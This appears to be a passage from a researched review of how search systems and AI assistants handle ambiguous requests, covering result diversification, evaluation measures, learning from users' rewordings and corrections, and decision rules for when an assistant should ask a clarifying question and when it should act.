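| 1, 0, 0 | 48.0% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 72.0% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 81.6% |
| 2, 1, 1 | 89.6% |
| 4, 3, 3 (full list of ten) | 99.6% |
| 6, 3, 1 (ten results in proportion to demand) | 97.8% |

The third result goes to the player again, because a second page about it helps more people than a first page about the village.

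This method finds the best list if every page serves only one reading, but it can miss the best list if some pages serve several. For example, a query might have two equally common readings, a general page that satisfies 80% of the users with each reading, and two specialized pages that each satisfy everyone with one reading and nobody with the other. The method picks the general page first because it is the best single result. Adding a specialized page brings the total to 90%, but the two specialized pages together would have satisfied everyone.

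Pages that serve several readings seem uncommon. Liu, Song and colleagues, in *Building a Test Collection for Evaluating Search Result Diversity*, had people judge about 213 pages for each of 50 ambiguous queries. Only about seven pages per query were relevant to more than one meaning, and most of these came from dictionary-type websites. Such a page might tell someone what "flash" can mean, but it wouldn't help them install Flash Player.

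The formula also assumes that two pages on the same reading fail independently. But both pages about the player might explain how to install it when the person wants to remove it. The second page would then add even less than the formula predicts, which strengthens the case for covering another reading. However, one useful result isn't always enough. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that someone looking for opinions on a product needs several.

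The new method's gains were small when people judged the results. Seven crowd workers judged each of 200 queries. Each worker picked one of three possible topics and rated the top five results from the new method and from a commercial search engine. The researchers scored each list for each topic and weighted the scores by how many workers had picked that topic. The average was 0.869 for the new method and 0.860 for the search engine. Workers disagreed on the topic for more than 70% of the queries, but the list of three may have suggested meanings they wouldn't have thought of.

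### Giving credit for coverage

Older measures of search quality judged each page on its own, so a list with three copies of one relevant page could get full credit for all three. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, proposed α-nDCG, which gives less credit for repetition. Assessors list items that people who type the query might want and note which of them each page provides. A page earns one point for each item that no earlier page provided. That credit is multiplied by 1 − α for every earlier page that provided the item, so with α at 0.5 the second page to provide the same item earns half a point for it and the third earns a quarter.

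In one of their examples, the query is "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)" and the items are answers to six questions about the company. The top result answered two of the questions. The next two only repeated its answer about who had tried to take over the company, so the first three results earned 2, 0.5 and 0.25 points. The best possible order would have earned 2, 2 and 1 in those positions. After a discount for lower positions, the first three results score 65% of the ideal.

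Clarke and colleagues used 75 topics to test two versions of query expansion that takes its extra words from the top results. Both improved the results when repetition carried no penalty, but neither brought any gain when the new measure penalized it with α at 0.5. Expansion probably found more pages like the ones already at the top.

In 2009, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST, used α-nDCG to compare systems from 18 research groups. Each of the 50 queries had three to eight subtopics based on a search engine's logs. "The current", for example, could refer to a Minnesota radio program, two newspapers or a magazine. Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff report in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track* that efforts to generate diversity "met with mixed success".

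The organizers also submitted the queries to a commercial search engine and kept only the results in the smaller of the track's two collections of web pages. This baseline scored 0.369, while the best official entry scored 0.282 on the same collection and 0.316 on the larger one. The search engine may have been diversifying its results too. But entries that found more relevant pages also tended to cover more subtopics, so much of the search engine's advantage probably came from being good at search in general.

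TREC treated every subtopic of a query as equally likely and mostly left out unusual ones. This avoids estimating how many people want each subtopic, but it gives too much credit for variety when nearly everyone wants the same thing.

### Whether searchers preferred the varied lists

Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, checked the TREC scores against the preferences of 296 crowd workers. They first asked people to consider all the meanings of an ambiguous query when comparing two lists of results, but people couldn't do this reliably. In the main study, each person imagined wanting one particular subtopic and chose the better list for it. The researchers then combined these votes across subtopics.

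The two lists in each pair had the same number of relevant results in their top ten but covered different numbers of subtopics. The combined votes favored the list with the higher α-nDCG in 64% of 78 pairs and the other list in 31%. A simple count of subtopics predicted preferences about as well (69%).

People seldom mentioned variety when they explained a choice. Of the 1,307 comments the researchers sorted by reason, 66 were about the range of results and 332 were about the results being on topic. That makes sense, since a varied list is more likely to include the radio program that someone wants, but that person has no use for the newspapers on it.

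### What diversification needs

To diversify, a system needs a list of possible readings. Agrawal and colleagues used categories from a web directory, and Santos, Macdonald and Ounis took rewordings of the query from search engines. Neither source would help much with "delete the old reports in this folder", because the possible readings depend on what is in the folder.

The system also has to estimate how common each reading is, although rough estimates may be enough. If every page satisfies a share v of the people who want its reading, the second result should go to the second reading whenever

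P(second reading) > (1 − v) × P(first reading)

With v at 0.8, the second reading only has to be a fifth as common as the first, so a system could badly misjudge the shares and still choose correctly. With v at 0.3, it has to be 70% as common. In the "flash" example, the second reading's 30% share is less than 70% of the first's 60%, so another page about the player would be the better choice. Covering a second reading therefore makes most sense when one result is usually enough for the people who want the first.

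Finally, the system needs room for several results. Systems that write an answer usually provide just one, as *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) points out, so an assistant has to fit any alternatives into that answer.

### Answers that cover several readings

The AmbigQA dataset includes an answer for each reading of its ambiguous questions, so researchers could test whether a system found them all. ASQA, which followed in 2022, required a single long answer covering the different readings. Scores on these questions are only a rough guide. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some of AmbigQA's readings were implausible, and *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) filtered out about 30% of the questions because their answers change over time.

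A long answer can also leave the reader to work out which part applies to them. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small language model to list up to five readings, each with its own answer. If someone asks a film database to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model can write and label a database query for each reading, whereas a paragraph of prose couldn't combine the two. Training rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for avoiding extra answers to clear ones.

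The trained model gave every valid answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database questions, compared with 3.8% for the same model when the researchers only told it to list readings. For conversational questions about a passage of text, the figures were 61.0% and 45.5%.

The model also gave many unnecessary answers. When a conversational question had only one meaning, it usually included the right answer, but on average only 40.7% of the answers it gave were correct. About 88% of the conversational test questions were clear, so its users would probably see needless alternatives more often than useful ones. Another version, trained to imitate example answers, reached 70.6% on the clear questions but gave every valid answer for only 20.3% of the ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata consider extra readings preferable to a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. That seems right for a question about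 a drug dose, but not for most questions about films.

A model may also recognize every reading and still leave out part of the answer to each. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 with a search tool on questions such as which films were directed by a cast member of *City of God*, a title shared by a 2002 film and a 2011 one. GPT-5 gave the complete set of answers for 13% of the ambiguous questions, which averaged 3.3 readings, and for 21% of the unambiguous ones. Most of the answers the models did give were correct. GPT-5 also did badly on the unambiguous questions, so much of the difficulty must come from compiling long lists. The reference answers were only about 91% correct, and newer models probably do better.

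Some tests of assistants now let a model answer each reading of an ambiguous question instead of asking which one the person meant. One is *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models recognize questions they shouldn't simply answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports that in ordinary use, models mostly give a single answer, even when they can identify the ambiguity if asked.

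### The cost of reading the alternatives

A short conditional answer is often the best way to cover two readings. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, an assistant can reply, "Tbilisi, or Atlanta if you mean the US state."

Berant and colleagues suggest a way to decide whether an answer should cover another reading. They score a conversation by the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for each word of the assistant's answer and each question it asks. Covering another reading is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty for the extra words. Suppose 30% of people who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the state. Adding Atlanta in eight words raises expected accuracy by 30 points, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 3.75 points per word.

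Now suppose someone asks for a report, and the second reading would need a separate 800-word version. If the chance that they want it is still 30%, adding it is worthwhile only if each extra word lowers the response's value by less than 0.0375 points, a hundredth of the limit for the eight-word addition. At about 240 words a minute, the eight words take two seconds to read and the 800 take more than three minutes.

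Developers choose these penalties rather than measuring how much people mind reading. In training, a language model plays the user and is given the intended reading when it picks out the relevant part of the answer. A real person may overlook the part they need or not notice that the answer covers two cases. But they can also skip a clearly labeled alternative without reading it all, so a word count may overstate the effort of reading.

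Conditional answers become impractical when they have too many conditions. Someone who asks whether they need a visa for Japan could hold any of nearly 200 passports, and asking which one is much shorter than listing the rules for each. Saparina and Lapata also suggest that questions may work better than lists when there are more than five readings.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people like assistants to cover several readings. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a related experiment on what happens when an AI partner says it is unsure. When the researchers added these hedges only to wrong turns, people accepted 34% of those turns, compared with 59% without the hedge. When the system decided where to hedge, 31% of the turns it hedged were correct. People accepted 49% of those correct turns, compared with 87% without the hedge, although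 the differences for the self-hedging system were not statistically significant overall. If lists of readings have a similar effect, an unnecessary alternative could make people doubt a good answer as well as waste their time.

### Drafts in several versions

An assistant can write three versions of an email almost as easily as one, but the person still has to read and compare them. Several versions work well for a subject line or an opening sentence, because people can compare them at a glance. For a longer piece, the assistant could write the opening paragraph in two ways and finish the one the person chooses. For example, an applicant who wants a better cover letter could choose between a warmer and a more formal opening before the assistant revises the rest.

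One version may often be enough. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three participants judged several responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. A first and a second draft would therefore often both have been acceptable. The study doesn't show whether people would rather have a choice.

Versions are more useful when they differ in a way that matters to the person. One draft of a complaint to a landlord could ask for a repair and another for a rent reduction, since the person may not have decided which to request. Three drafts that ask for the same repair in slightly different words cover only one option, like six search results that are all about the Flash player.

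### Where covering every reading fails

Agrawal's objective counts only whether a person finds something useful, because an irrelevant search result does little harm, whereas an action based on the wrong reading can do a lot. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether "old reports" means reports written long ago or reports replaced by newer versions, so it deletes both. This would score perfectly on Agrawal's objective, because the files the person wanted deleted are gone under either reading. But if they meant only the replaced reports, the agent has also deleted old reports that are still current, such as the final 2019 report. It could safely cover both readings by listing the files for each and deleting nothing until the person chooses a list.

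Sometimes an agent can't act on both readings of a request. It can't send an email both today and next Monday if the person wants it to arrive only once. In other cases, acting on both is possible but expensive, such as buying two non-refundable train tickets because "Friday" could mean this week or next. The agent can still look up both trains and show the times and prices, since that doesn't commit the person to anything.

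Spoken replies leave less room for alternatives, even for a simple question. "Tbilisi, or Atlanta if you mean the US state" works aloud, but five film titles with their casts would not. People can skip items on a screen, but they have to listen to each one an assistant reads aloud, and may have forgotten the first by the time the third begins. Berant and colleagues note that listing several readings can be cumbersome by voice or on a small screen. Clarifying questions are also harder to offer by voice. A search engine can show one above its results, where people can ignore it. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) explains that a system that only speaks may not be able to present both at once, so it has to decide at each turn whether to ask or answer.

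## What do people's rewordings reveal?

When a system misreads a request, the person can reword it. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who types "la map" to find a map of Louisiana. If the results are all maps of Los Angeles, they will probably type "Louisiana map" next. Researchers call the second query a reformulation, and it can show what the person meant by the first one without anyone having to ask.

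### How people reword their queries

Huang and Efthimiadis (2009), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs*, wrote a program to sort the rewordings in search records that AOL released in 2006. It recognizes thirteen kinds of change, including these:

| Change | Example | Median time after the first query |
|---|---|---|
| Adding words | "eastlake home" to "eastlake home price index" | 63 seconds |
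| Removing words | "yahoo stock price" to "price yahoo" | 68 seconds |
| Substituting a related word | "easter egg search" to "easter egg hunt" | 73 seconds |
| Expanding an acronym | "pda" to "personal digital assistant" | 42 seconds |
| Correcting spelling | "reformualtion" to "reformulation" | 22 seconds |

Adding words usually narrows a search, and removing them usually broadens it.

To test the program, Huang and Efthimiadis read all the queries of 100 users and picked out the rewordings themselves. Excluding exact repeats, 27.3% of the 9,091 pairs of consecutive queries were rewordings. They cite a study of the Dogpile search site that put the share at 37%.

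The program missed 39% of the rewordings the researchers had found by hand. In just over half of a sample of the missed ones, the person had rephrased the whole query, for example from "how to calculate nutritional values" to "weight watchers calculator". This suggests that about a fifth of all rewordings were complete rephrasings. They are hard for a program to recognize because the two queries may have no words in common, but they can reveal a lot about why the person was searching.

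People sometimes reword a query that worked. Those who substituted a related word after clicking a result were three times as likely to click again as not. Those who hadn't clicked before substituting usually didn't click afterward either. People seem to use substitution mainly to improve on results that are already fairly good. Spelling corrections, by contrast, helped most when the first query had produced no click.

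### Rewording as a sign of failure

Clough and colleagues treated a quick rewording as a sign that the first results had missed something. Hassan and colleagues tested how reliable such signs are, using about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine. At least three judges studied each session and decided whether the first query had satisfied the person. The researchers then compared several rules for predicting the judges' verdicts:

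| The rule counts a search as successful if | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person clicked a result | 38.9% |
| They clicked a result and stayed at least 30 seconds | 56.1% |
| They clicked a result and stayed at least 50 seconds | 60.6% |
| Their next query did not reword the first | 79.2% |
| A program that weighs both clicks and rewording predicts success | 84.2% |

A click can count as a success even when the searcher hasn't found what they wanted. One searcher typed "greenfield, mn accident" and opened a page about a different accident, two years before the one they meant. They stayed for 36 seconds, which the 30-second rule counts as success. Their next query was "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota".

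The time between queries can also help show whether the first search went well. In a week of search records, people who typed an overlapping second query within five minutes were 30% less likely than average to have spent at least half a minute on a result of the first. Those who took longer were 40% more likely than average to have done so. Many of them were probably continuing a search that was going well, such as one that moved from "christmas crafts for kids" to "easy snowman christmas crafts". But someone who types similar queries in quick succession, such as the heights of six film stars, may also be satisfied each time.

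The accuracy figures imply that about 60% of the searches in this sample had failed, so a rule that always predicted failure would have done as well as the best click rule. The judges could also see the next query when they made their decision. If they assumed that a rewording meant dissatisfaction, the rewording rule's accuracy partly reflects that assumption.

Failures without a rewording are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn from these records. Of the failures the rewording rule flagged, 98% were real, but it caught only 68% of all failures. Hassan and colleagues also looked at data in which searchers had rated their own tasks. Of the 1,025 tasks with up to five queries that people called unsuccessful, 521 had only one query, so in about half of these failures the searcher had not tried again.

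### Why clicks and silence mislead

People click results partly because the search engine put them first. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often, but clicked the first much more often.

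The first result might have been better. To check, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and had other people judge which looked more promising. When the judges preferred the result in first place and the student clicked only one of the two, the student chose the first in 34 of 36 cases. When the judges preferred the result in second place, students still chose the first in 15 of 24 cases.

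The researchers also reversed the whole list for some students, who then clicked results that were less relevant on average. A click therefore shows that a result looked good compared with the others the person noticed, but it might still be poor.

Joachims and colleagues found a way to use clicks despite this. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between two judges. But the method needs a list of results, so it doesn't work when an assistant gives a single answer.

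A person who doesn't click or search again might have given up, or might have read the answer on the results page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, call the second case good abandonment. They sampled Google queries after which the user didn't click or search again for 24 hours, and judged whether a results page could in principle have answered each one. A page could have answered "1 USD in GBP", but not "free ringtones". The share of these queries that a page could have answered ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States.

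These figures are upper limits because the researchers guessed each need from the query, included doubtful cases, and imagined an ideal results page. The pages Google had actually shown contained a clear or possible answer for an average of 56% of the answerable queries on computers and 70% on phones.

Silence is even harder to interpret after an assistant's reply, because the reply usually contains the whole answer. Someone who got what they wanted and someone who gave up in annoyance may both close the window.

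### How Alexa learned from second attempts

Amazon used its customers' rewordings to repair failed requests to Alexa, its voice assistant (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019, *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*). If Alexa heard "play maj and dragons", for example, it couldn't find an artist of that name. Some customers gave up, but others tried again until Alexa heard the band's name correctly, as in "play imagine dragons".

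The system starts with three months of anonymized requests from millions of customers. It groups a customer's requests into a session if each comes within 45 seconds of the one before. It also converts each request into a structured form, such as a request to play a particular album. A session counts as a failure if the customer interrupts Alexa, or gives up after Alexa fails to carry out the request. Every other session counts as a success.

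From these sessions, the system builds a Markov chain, a model of how often each request leads to another request, to success or to failure. For a request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, it calculates:

score(t) = P(success right after t) × Σ P(s leads to t in n steps)

The sum (Σ) runs over every number of steps *n*. The system picks the replacement with the highest score if that score is higher than the chance that *s* succeeds unchanged.

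Suppose that after "play maj and dragons", 10% of sessions end in success, 30% end in failure, and 60% continue with "play imagine dragons", which then succeeds 90% of the time. The replacement scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, well above the original's 0.10, so Alexa makes the change. If only 5% of sessions continued with the band's name, the replacement would score 0.045 and Alexa would keep the original request. A replacement therefore scores higher when more people choose it themselves. In practice, the system also required a minimum number of customers.

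The calculations run separately from Alexa's conversations and update a table of requests and replacements every day. When a customer speaks, Alexa looks up the recognized words in the table and silently substitutes the replacement if there is one. It doesn't ask for confirmation because the developers thought frequent questions would annoy people. Another check removes replacements that do significantly worse than the original requests.

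Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 replacements to be accurate. In a live comparison lasting more than two weeks, the failure rate was over 30% lower with the replacements. Three months after launch, replacements that had significantly improved results outnumbered those that had made them worse by 11.8 to 1. A separate program detected failures from the customer's words and Alexa's response, so customers who accepted the wrong song without complaint may have counted as satisfied.

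People's second attempts may not show what they first wanted, so learning from them can introduce errors. The system changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such errors arise when a request fails for a while and people settle for something similar. Taylor's library users similarly asked for what they thought the library could supply.

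The replacements also distorted the data the system later learned from. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) describe how Alexa learned to change "play theme" to "play team by lorde". Customers stopped repeating themselves, so "play theme" began to look successful, and the system dropped the replacement. The failures then returned until it learned the same replacement again. If the system instead treated replacements as if customers had said them, a bad replacement could make a good request look faulty. To solve both problems, the researchers recorded replacements separately and compared how requests fared with and without them. This reduced failures by up to 31% relative to the earlier model.

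### Corrections in chats

In a follow-up message, a user can tell an assistant outright what was wrong with its last answer. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 17% expressed criticism, 1% expressed approval and 82% expressed neither.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more criticism when they read 34 WildChat conversations themselves. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them, and feedback was rarely positive. The sample is tiny, but much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams defined negative feedback. Liu and colleagues included requests for information missing from the previous answer, whereas Peng's team counted a message as neutral unless it explicitly expressed a view.

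Neither study shows how often an assistant misread the request. "The third total is wrong" and "I meant the financial year" would both count as criticism, but only the second corrects a misreading. Many of the conversations involved models from 2023, and newer models probably get fewer complaints.

Complaints are noisy training data, partly because users sometimes object to good responses. Peng and colleagues used the feedback to train a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train other models to write better ones. Among about 186,000 training examples, they found 572 in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected the labels. One version of the reward model scored a proper refusal above the alternative in 90.4% of test cases with the corrections, but in only 28.5% without them. Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that users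 sometimes praised a model for going along with a harmful request.

The feedback was still useful after this cleaning. The larger version of Peng and colleagues' reward model beat much bigger conventional ones on a test that included misleading differences in style and length, but did worse on another common test.

Training a model on responses written to address users' complaints can make it worse at some requests, even when the complaints are reasonable. Liu and colleagues took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new responses, some from the request alone and others from the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models to give these responses to the original requests. With data from WildChat, including the complaints raised both models' scores on a set of short questions but lowered their scores on a set of longer, more detailed requests, in one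 case from 51.7 to 31.8.

The researchers suggest this may be because the detailed requests were already clear, and training a model to guess at unspoken wishes made it follow instructions less closely. Suppose two users ask for a chart, and then one asks for a label on the vertical axis while the other asks for the chart to be purple. Most people would want the label from the start, but few would want the purple. Alexa's developers guarded against learning such individual preferences by accepting a change only when many customers had made it, whereas a single complaint in a chat may reflect only one person's taste.

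### When requirements arrive one at a time

Follow-ups often add a requirement instead of correcting a mistake, and most of the rewordings in Wen and colleagues' research logs did so. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle requirements that arrive this way. The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. A language model playing the user then revealed at most one piece per message.

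In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants to know how long it will take to have 60. After four messages, the answer appears to be three hours. The fifth message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to abandon that answer.

The fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. Strong and weak models lost similar proportions of their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its original score and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B kept 62.5%. When all the pieces arrived in one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original scores, so splitting up the instructions removed little information.

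Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. They tended to answer before they had all the details, make assumptions about the missing ones, and then rely too heavily on those early answers.

Repeating the requirements helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the requirements arrived one by one, 76.6 when a final message restated them all, and 90.9 when the same list opened a new conversation. Since the list contained the same information in the last two cases, the earlier exchange must have lowered the score by about 14 points. A user whose chat has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one and put everything they have learned into the first message.

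Later work suggests that developers can fix much of this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% for several fairly small open models on arithmetic problems. Training recovered 75–100% of the loss, though the smallest model then did worse on complete instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that systems that look up documents before answering also became less accurate when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. The 39% average is therefore a poor guide to any one current model.

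These experiments also make the user's job easier than it is in reality. The simulated user has the full list of requirements and keeps revealing them until the model succeeds or the list runs out, so it never has to notice that an answer is wrong.

### Misreadings that nobody notices

People can correct a misreading only if they notice it. Misreadings are fairly easy to notice in a list of links, since someone looking for Louisiana can see "Los Angeles" in every title. The AOL users who corrected their spelling typically did so within about 20 seconds.

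Misreadings are much harder to see in finished work. Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a twelve-page report on last year's sales. The assistant covers January to December, but the company's financial year starts in April. The totals look plausible and the report reads well, so the manager thanks the assistant and sends it to the board, and the record of the conversation contains no correction.

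A misreading can go unnoticed for even longer in code. A program written to remove duplicate customers might keep each customer's oldest address when the person who asked for it wanted the newest. The program runs without errors and the customer list gets shorter, as expected, so the person may find out only when letters start coming back weeks later. They might then fix the program themselves without returning to the chat. Alexa's sessions allowed 45 seconds between requests, and the quick-rewording rule for search allows five minutes, so neither would catch this misreading.

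Some people can't check the result at all, such as those who ask for a translation into a language they don't read. Belkin and colleagues' account of searching suggests this is common, since people often ask for help because they lack the knowledge to judge the answer.

Direct measurements of how often users overlook a misreading are hard to find. But corrections in chats probably overrepresent misreadings that are easy to see, such as the wrong tone or length, relative to those hidden in a calculation or a line of code. A developer who trained a model only on complaints could reduce the visible misreadings and see complaints fall, while the hidden ones stayed as common as before.

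An assistant can make a misreading easier to notice by stating its interpretation where the person will see it. If the sales report opened with "These figures cover January to December", the manager could correct the dates before reading further. Similarly, the assistant could tell the programmer that the program keeps the oldest address. This only works when the assistant has identified the choice it made, and people could easily skip a long list of assumptions.

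## When is it worth asking before acting?

If an assistant states its interpretation at the top of a finished report, the person can catch a misreading, but only after the work is done. Asking first could prevent the misreading, but it interrupts the person, and the interruption is unnecessary if the assistant had already understood the request. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a simple way to weigh these two risks, and recent methods for language models use much the same reasoning.

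### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz designed the rule for software that offers help without waiting for a request. The software estimates the probability *p* that a person has a particular goal, such as scheduling a meeting. The person either has the goal or doesn't, and the software either acts or does nothing, which makes four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, called its utility. The software then compares the expected value of its two options:

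acting = *p* × (value of acting if they have the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if they don't)

doing nothing = *p* × (value of doing nothing if they have the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value of doing nothing if they don't)

Acting becomes more attractive as *p* rises, and above a certain threshold it is the better choice.

The software can also ask the person what they want, which adds two more outcomes. Suppose a program that can open someone's calendar uses these values:

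| What the program does | The person wants the calendar | The person doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1 | 0.2 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the program can't ask, it should open the calendar whenever *p* is above 57%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below about 38%, ask between 38% and 83%, and open the calendar above 83%. At 60%, for example, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, compared with 0.68 for opening the calendar and 0.64 for doing nothing.

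The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task. If that lowers the value of opening an unwanted calendar from 0.2 to 0, the probability that the user wants it has to reach 87.5% before the program opens it unasked. Someone in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help. If that lowers the value of doing nothing when they want the calendar from 0.4 to 0.1, the program should start asking at a probability of 27% instead of 38%.

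### A calendar assistant that did less when unsure

Horvitz used this rule in LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's Outlook email software. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment for the person to check. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what each person did.

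LookOut could sometimes infer with confidence that someone wanted to schedule a meeting but couldn't determine the day and time. It then opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the person. Horvitz describes this as a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. The person only has to add the appointment, rather than notice and undo one made for the wrong day.

Horvitz's team also tried to make LookOut's questions less of a nuisance. If the person didn't reply, the question disappeared after a time that depended on how likely they were to want help. The team had found that people took longer to read long emails before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer before offering to help with those.

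Horvitz reports no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so the paper explains why the rule makes sense but doesn't show how much time it saved.

### Deleting the old reports

A person who tells an agent to "delete the old reports in this folder" wants something done, so the agent's main choice is between acting on its best guess and asking. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose also that asking is worth 0.9 if the guess is right, because the person only has to say yes, and 0.6 if it is wrong, because the person has to explain what they meant and wait for the agent to start again.

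If the agent thinks its guess has probability *p* of being right, acting is worth *p* and asking is worth 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*). Acting is better only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%.

We can find this threshold more quickly by comparing asking with acting. Asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 when the guess is right and raises it by 0.6 when the guess is wrong, so the agent should act only if its guess is more than six times as likely to be right as wrong.

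The threshold depends heavily on how bad a wrong deletion would be:

| If the agent deletes the wrong files | Value | How sure it must be to act |
|---|---|---|
| The person notices and easily restores them | 0.5 | Over 50% |
| The person notices only half the time | 0.25 | Over 78% |
| The person loses the benefit of the whole task | 0 | Over 86% |
| The person loses something much more valuable than the task | −5 | Over 98% |

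The last row extends Horvitz's scale below zero because losing the only copy of the final 2019 report could be far worse than leaving the folder untidy.

An agent can also lower the confidence it needs to act without asking by taking a less drastic action. If it moves the files to a bin instead of erasing them, the value of a wrong guess may rise from 0 to 0.5, and the agent then needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure.

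Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, designed an assistant that takes possible later corrections into account when deciding whether to ask a question. It estimates the result of acting on its best guess, being corrected by the user and trying again, then subtracts the effort of the correction and compares this with the expected result of asking first. In a question-answering test where simulated users could correct a wrong answer, it often calculated that asking brought no benefit. This makes sense, since saying "no, I meant the women's team" takes about as much effort after a wrong answer as in reply to a question.

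But people can only correct a mistake if they notice it. The manager who sent the board a sales report for the wrong twelve months could easily have asked for another version, but didn't know one was needed. As the second row of the table shows, if people notice only half of an agent's reversible mistakes, the agent needs to be 78% sure before acting, instead of 50%.

### When an answer would change nothing

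Horvitz's rule treats asking as a single option, but some questions are much more useful than others. Decision theorists measure a question's usefulness by its value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by hearing the answer first than by acting now. A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the agent does and the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

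Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that "old" means replaced by a newer version and a 30% chance that it means written long ago. If it acts on the more likely meaning, it succeeds 70% of the time. If it asks which the person meant and gets a clear answer, it succeeds every time. Asking therefore raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points, a benefit that must be weighed against the inconvenience of asking.

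Now suppose the assistant asks whether the disk is full. It expects yes and no to be equally likely, and it expects a yes to lower the chance that deleting the replaced reports is right from 70% to 60%, and a no to raise it to 80%. It would learn something about the person's intent from either answer, but it would delete the replaced reports in both cases. Its average chance of success would still be 70%, so the question is worth nothing.

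Even a first clarifying question can be useless if every answer would lead to the same action. A request to delete "old reports" could mean the reports written long ago or the ones that newer versions have replaced. If those are the same files, both meanings lead to the same deletions.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models make this calculation. The model estimates the probability of each possible intent, generates possible answers to each candidate question, and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. After subtracting a fixed penalty for asking, it asks the question with the highest value, or acts if no question has a positive value. The paper tested this method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. It weighted a correct diagnosis ten times as heavily as a correct animal guess, so a question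 could be worth asking about a disease even if an equally informative one about an animal was not.

The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the alternatives separately for each task and question penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and diagnosis game, it scored 5.01 when the penalty was 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But when the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The method asks only when the estimated benefit exceeds the penalty, so with accurate estimates it should do at least as well on average as never asking. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

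The method also considers only one question at a time. Suppose a cheap non-refundable ticket is the best choice only if the traveller is sure of both the date and the destination. If confirming just one of these would still leave the refundable ticket as the safer choice, the method assigns no value to asking about either, so the agent asks about neither.

### Ranking questions by their likely answers

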